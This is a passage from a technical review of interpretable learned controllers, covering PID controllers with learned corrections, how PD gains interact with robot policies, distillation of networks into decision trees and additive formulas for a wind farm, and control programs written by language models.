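Félix-Arredondo and colleagues tested this design on three families of simulated plants: linear oscillators, oscillators with a nonlinear spring, and plants whose response levels off as the command grows. Their controller has 118 trainable numbers, five of which belong to the PID part: the three gains, a filter setting and a setting that stops the integral from building up. They trained it on 64 plants from each family and tested it on 64 others.

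The researchers fixed their test procedure before generating any test data. Their main target was a controller that started from generic PID gains and achieved a penalty at least 5% lower than that of the best PID controller a very large search could find. The penalty consists mostly of squared tracking error. They also trained a version that started from the heavily tuned gains.

| Change in cost compared with the heavily tuned PID | Linear | Nonlinear spring | Levelling response |
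|---|---|---|---|
| PID and correction, trained from generic gains | −3.7% | +14.0% | +3.0% |
| PID and correction, trained from the tuned gains | −3.5% | −3.5% | −1.9% |
| PID alone, trained further from the tuned gains | −1.1% | −0.8% | −1.7% |

The version with generic gains missed the target in all three families and did worse than the tuned PID in two. Starting from the tuned gains improved results slightly but consistently. The researchers added the last row after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence. It suggests the correction itself produced most of the improvement for the oscillators but very little for the third family.

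On plants slightly outside the training range, the version trained from the tuned gains still had a 2.0% to 2.6% lower cost than the heavily tuned PID. The reduction was smaller than in the main tests for both kinds of oscillator and larger for the third family. On these plants, training the PID alone further made it worse than the original for both kinds of oscillator. However, the average absolute error did not fall in any of the main tests, and in the third family it rose from 0.057 to 0.074. The correction may reduce large errors while slightly increasing small ones, but the researchers did not test this.

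Tuning the PID controller's five readable numbers with the large search improved control more than adding the correction, which has 113 unreadable numbers. The search reduced the cost by 14.3%, 7.4% and 2.7% compared with a PID controller tuned on about as many simulated runs as one network, but it used 650 to 1,300 times as many simulations as a single training run.

PID gains can also mislead an engineer about how a trained controller behaves. In a typical run, training changed the proportional and integral gains by less than 4%, but the average size of the learned correction was 1.29 times that of the command the actuator applied for one kind of oscillator and 1.00 times for the other. The correction must therefore have worked partly against the PID command or pushed beyond the actuator's limits. For example, if Kp is 2 and the correction falls by 0.8 for each unit of error, the plant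 responds as if the gain were 1.2.

The maximum correction ρ_max has a clear meaning because it limits how far the command can depart from the PID formula. With a limit of 0.3 on an actuator that ranges from −2 to 2, the PID gains would still describe most of the response to a large error. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues tried limits of 0.3, 1 and 2 and kept the one that performed best on separate validation plants. They kept 2 for both kinds of oscillator, which lets the correction cancel any command the actuator can carry out. An engineer who wants the gains to stay informative has to choose a tighter limit and may lose some of the improvement.

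The controller keeps one classical guarantee, that the integral term removes any steady error if the loop settles and the actuator is within its limits. But none of the researchers' experiments changes a gain after training, so they do not show how a correction learned with one value of Kp would behave after an engineer changed that value.

### When a gain no longer sets stiffness

Many learned policies for robot arms output a target angle for each joint, and a PD loop converts it into a torque:

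τ = Kp·(q_target − q) − Kd·q′

Here q is the joint angle. If the target stays fixed, Kp is the stiffness of the joint, so engineers traditionally choose a low Kp for gentle contact and a high one for precision. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) showed in *Tune to Learn* that this rule fails when a policy supplies the targets, because the policy moves them in response to the arm's position.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose that near a resting angle q₀ the policy sets the target to q₀ − c·(q − q₀). Leaving out the damping, the torque is then

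τ = −Kp·(1 + c)·(q − q₀)

and the joint's effective stiffness is Kp·(1 + c). With Kp = 10 and c = 15, the stiffness is 160. With Kp = 320 and c = −0.9, it is only 32. The arm whose loops are 32 times softer is therefore five times stiffer.

Bronars and colleagues obtained almost exactly this reversal in simulation. They trained one policy on soft loops, pushing the arm at random and rewarding the policy for keeping it very close to a pose. They trained another on stiff loops, with a more forgiving reward and a penalty on abrupt changes of target. They then measured each arm's stiffness by pushing the robot's hand and dividing the force by the displacement. The policy trained on loops 32 times softer made the arm about five times as stiff.

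The gains still matter, but mainly through their effect on training. For policies that imitate demonstrations, soft and heavily damped loops worked best on all six simulated tasks. Policies with these gains succeeded in 85% of block-stacking runs, compared with 39% for other gains, and in 70% of dishwasher-opening runs, compared with 46%. To make the comparison fair, the researchers converted the same recorded torques into targets for each set of gains, which kept the demonstrated motion nearly the same. Soft, heavily damped loops also had the highest success rate on a real arm, where the researchers collected 100 new demonstrations at each of four gain settings.

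The explanation gives the gains a different meaning. If a policy makes independent random errors of strength σ² in its targets, the resulting position error has the variance

σ²·Kp/(2·Kd)

Halving Kp or doubling Kd halves the variance. The policies on soft loops made larger errors in their targets, but the arm strayed less from the demonstrated path. An engineer can therefore use Kp/Kd to gauge how much of the policy's error reaches the arm.

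Reinforcement learning was much less sensitive to the gains. After adjusting how the policy's outputs were scaled into targets, the researchers found successful policies across a more than hundredfold range of both gains.

When researchers moved policies from simulation to a real arm, stiff and heavily damped inner loops did worst. Under smooth test commands, these loops had matched the simulator best, with less than a tenth of the modelling error of other settings. They were also stable when tested alone and began to oscillate rapidly only once the policy was in control, so an engineer who tested only the inner loop would have approved the worst setting. The share of oscillating runs fell from 21.8% to 5.0% when the researchers trained policies that sent 10 commands a second instead of 100.

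A human operator can compensate for the gains much as a policy can. Bronars and colleagues asked 12 people to push a box with a remotely controlled arm, without telling them which gains it had. After adjusting how strongly the arm responded to their input device, the participants did about as well with soft, heavily damped loops as with the other settings.

Changing a gain after training is still risky, because the policy learned to set its targets for the old value. Suppose a policy presses on a table by setting the arm's target position 2 cm below the surface. With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the arm presses with 20 N. If an engineer doubles the stiffness and the policy keeps the same target, the force rises to 40 N.

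The same reasoning applies to quadrotor policies that send rotation-rate targets to a PID loop. The rate gain kr still determines how quickly the drone reaches its target rate, so engineers can tune and test that loop as usual. But the policy's local gain, which engineers have to compute from the network, replaces ka in the formulas for frequency and damping.

### Trees and formulas that imitate a network

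Distillation can also produce a readable student. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) used it for an offshore wind farm in Belgium. The farm schedules its output in advance. When it delivers more or less than planned, it pays or earns a price that depends on whether the deviation helped to balance the grid. The price is final only after each 15-minute period, but the controller must decide every minute whether to change the output.

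The researchers trained a network with reinforcement learning, recorded its actions and fitted a sum of simple functions to them:

action = constant + Σ fᵢ(zᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The inputs z include the latest price estimate and a forecast of the grid's surplus or shortage. Each fᵢ is a curve and each fᵢⱼ is a two-dimensional map, so an engineer can plot every part of the controller and see how much each one contributed to a decision.

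| Controller | Average cost (€ per MW per 15 minutes) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.22 | |
| Price threshold, common in industry | 1.47 | 54% |
| Decision tree with three levels of questions | 0.75 | 77% |
| Five curves and ten maps | 0.36 | 89% |
| One curve and six maps, chosen with expert input | 0.58 | 82% |
| Original network | 0.21 | 93% |

These results come from a simulation based on real measurements from the second half of 2023. Bruninx and colleagues did not run the controller on the wind farm.

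The seven-part student keeps most of the savings but accounts for only 57% of the variation in the network's actions. Its curves therefore explain its own decisions but are an unreliable guide to the network's. An operator who wants a readable controller has to run the student instead of the network.

The curves showed an especially sharp cut in output when the estimated price was between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour, although the researchers had expected the largest cuts at the lowest prices. In past data, the final price was more likely to be negative when the estimate fell in this range. The researchers suspect that other market participants react only at lower prices and can then overcorrect together.

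A decision tree can need thousands of leaves to copy a formula that an engineer could read at a glance, even though trees look simple. An ordinary tree compares one measurement at a time with a threshold and gives one fixed command in each leaf. Suppose it has to imitate u = 2·e to within 0.05, for errors e between −1 and 1. Each leaf can cover an error range of 0.05, so the tree needs 40 leaves. If it has to imitate the PD formula u = 2·e + e′ instead, and e′ also runs from −1 to 1, the largest rectangle a leaf can cover is 0.025 by 0.05, so the tree needs 3,200 leaves.

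Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled networks into decision trees with up to 1,024 leaves. The tree scored 488 points to the network's 500 on the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, but 1,815 to the network's 3,917 on a simulated two-legged walker. An engineer can trace any single decision in a tree of this size, often in about ten comparisons, but cannot understand the policy as a whole.

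Fixed commands also make the motion less smooth. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a student project, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) distilled a neural network that controlled a pendulum into a decision tree with seven levels. The tree balanced the pendulum in all 50 test runs, but it switched rapidly between pushing left and right, where the network had acted smoothly. On a real machine, such switching causes wear. Al-Tamari and Kadour kept the tree small by giving it a PD formula, the pendulum's angle plus a multiple of its rotation rate, as a ready-made input. The angles they report contradict each other, so it is unclear how far the pendulum still swung.

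A decision tree needs fewer leaves when each leaf contains a formula. *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees* (Mitrai, 2025) used such trees to imitate a controller that sets the flow into a chemical reactor. A tree with four formulas had an average error of 0.06 litres per minute, compared with 1.87 for an ordinary tree of the same depth.

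A written formula can still be meaningless, however. For concentrations x above 0.69, the original controller always commands 75 litres per minute. The formula in that leaf is

flow = 71.983 + 1.088·exp(x) − 0.407·x²·exp(x) + 0.421·x·exp(1/x)

This expression equals 75.0 for concentrations from 0.69 to 0.9, the highest in the data. An engineer could replace all four terms with 75 in this range, but would discover this by plotting the formula rather than by reading its coefficients. Mitrai attributes the expression's form partly to there being several equally good solutions.

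### Programs written by language models

A language model can write a controller as a short program, usually over many rounds. In each round, a test program runs the candidates in simulation, and the language model tries to improve on the best ones.

Language models are better at proposing a program's structure than at choosing exact numbers. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) therefore use a language model for the structure and an optimiser for the numbers. Their software replaces every number in a program with an adjustable parameter, which the optimiser tunes by trial and error. Most programs have fewer than 20 parameters, about the number of gains in a small cascade controller. Tuning raised the score from 533 to 591 for swinging up a pendulum and from 33.8 to 152.5 for a simulated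 four-legged robot. It therefore helped more on the harder task, where an engineer would also find it harder to set the numbers by hand.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to write programs for a simulated lunar lander. The best program has 59 lines. In simplified form, it fires the main engine according to these rules, in the simulator's own units:

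| Height | Fires the main engine when the descent is faster than |
|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Below 0.2 | 0.2 |

Other rules fire the side engines to correct tilt and sideways drift. An engineer who wanted a softer touchdown would know to change the last number in the table first. The effect would also depend on the rule above it, because the lander can still be descending at 0.5 when it reaches a height of 0.2.

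The program averaged 144 points, compared with 214 for a network trained with PPO. However, it reached the 200 points needed for success in 70% of episodes, compared with 60% for the network. The higher success rate is weak evidence in the program's favor. Guo and colleagues score each program on ten episodes during the search, and if they also measured the success rates over ten episodes, the difference is one landing.

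The averages also suggest that the program's failures are worse than the network's. If the program's successful episodes scored at least 200, the others averaged at most 12 points. The network was more consistent, so many of its failures were probably near misses. Newer language models may well narrow the gap in average score. In the same study, increasing the number of requests to the language model from about 45 to about 200 raised the score from 67 to 144 and shortened the program from 80 lines to 59.

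### Has anyone edited a readable controller and measured the result?

Guo and colleagues note that an expert could change the lander's thresholds without retraining, but their experiments do not test this. The wind-farm study comes closer to measuring the effect of an edit. In the 15-part version of its controller, one curve reduced the farm's output further whenever the farm had already delivered less than planned in the current period. Bruninx and colleagues considered this reasonable if the farm was holding back power on purpose. But the shortfall could also come from a poor wind forecast, and the controller would then increase it even if the grid needed more power.

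The researchers replaced the curve with a map that also takes the forecast error into account, removed other parts that they could not justify to the grid operator, and refitted the model. The average cost rose from 0.36 to 0.63 euros, then fell to 0.58 when they gave more weight to the moments when good decisions earned the most. An expert had found an unwanted rule by reading the controller, but the researchers made several changes at once and refitted everything that remained, so the figures do not isolate the effect of removing that rule.

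An engineer can change the command in one leaf of a tree without changing the commands in the others, as with the cells of a circuit-based controller. Ringer and Tokic tested a different kind of edit, in which a program removes the branches that the policy uses least, runs the policy again and rejects the cut if the score falls too far. For a lunar lander with continuously adjustable engines, the score fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116, then rose to 206 with 32. Scores varied widely between episodes, so some of these changes may be due to chance. A rarely used branch may also handle an emergency that did not occur in the test runs.

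These edits make a tree smaller, but Ringer and Tokic did not test whether people understand smaller trees better. They used the number of leaves as a stand-in for readability. They note that a larger tree can be easier to follow if its questions concern familiar quantities, and they call for user studies to find out which measures match what people understand.
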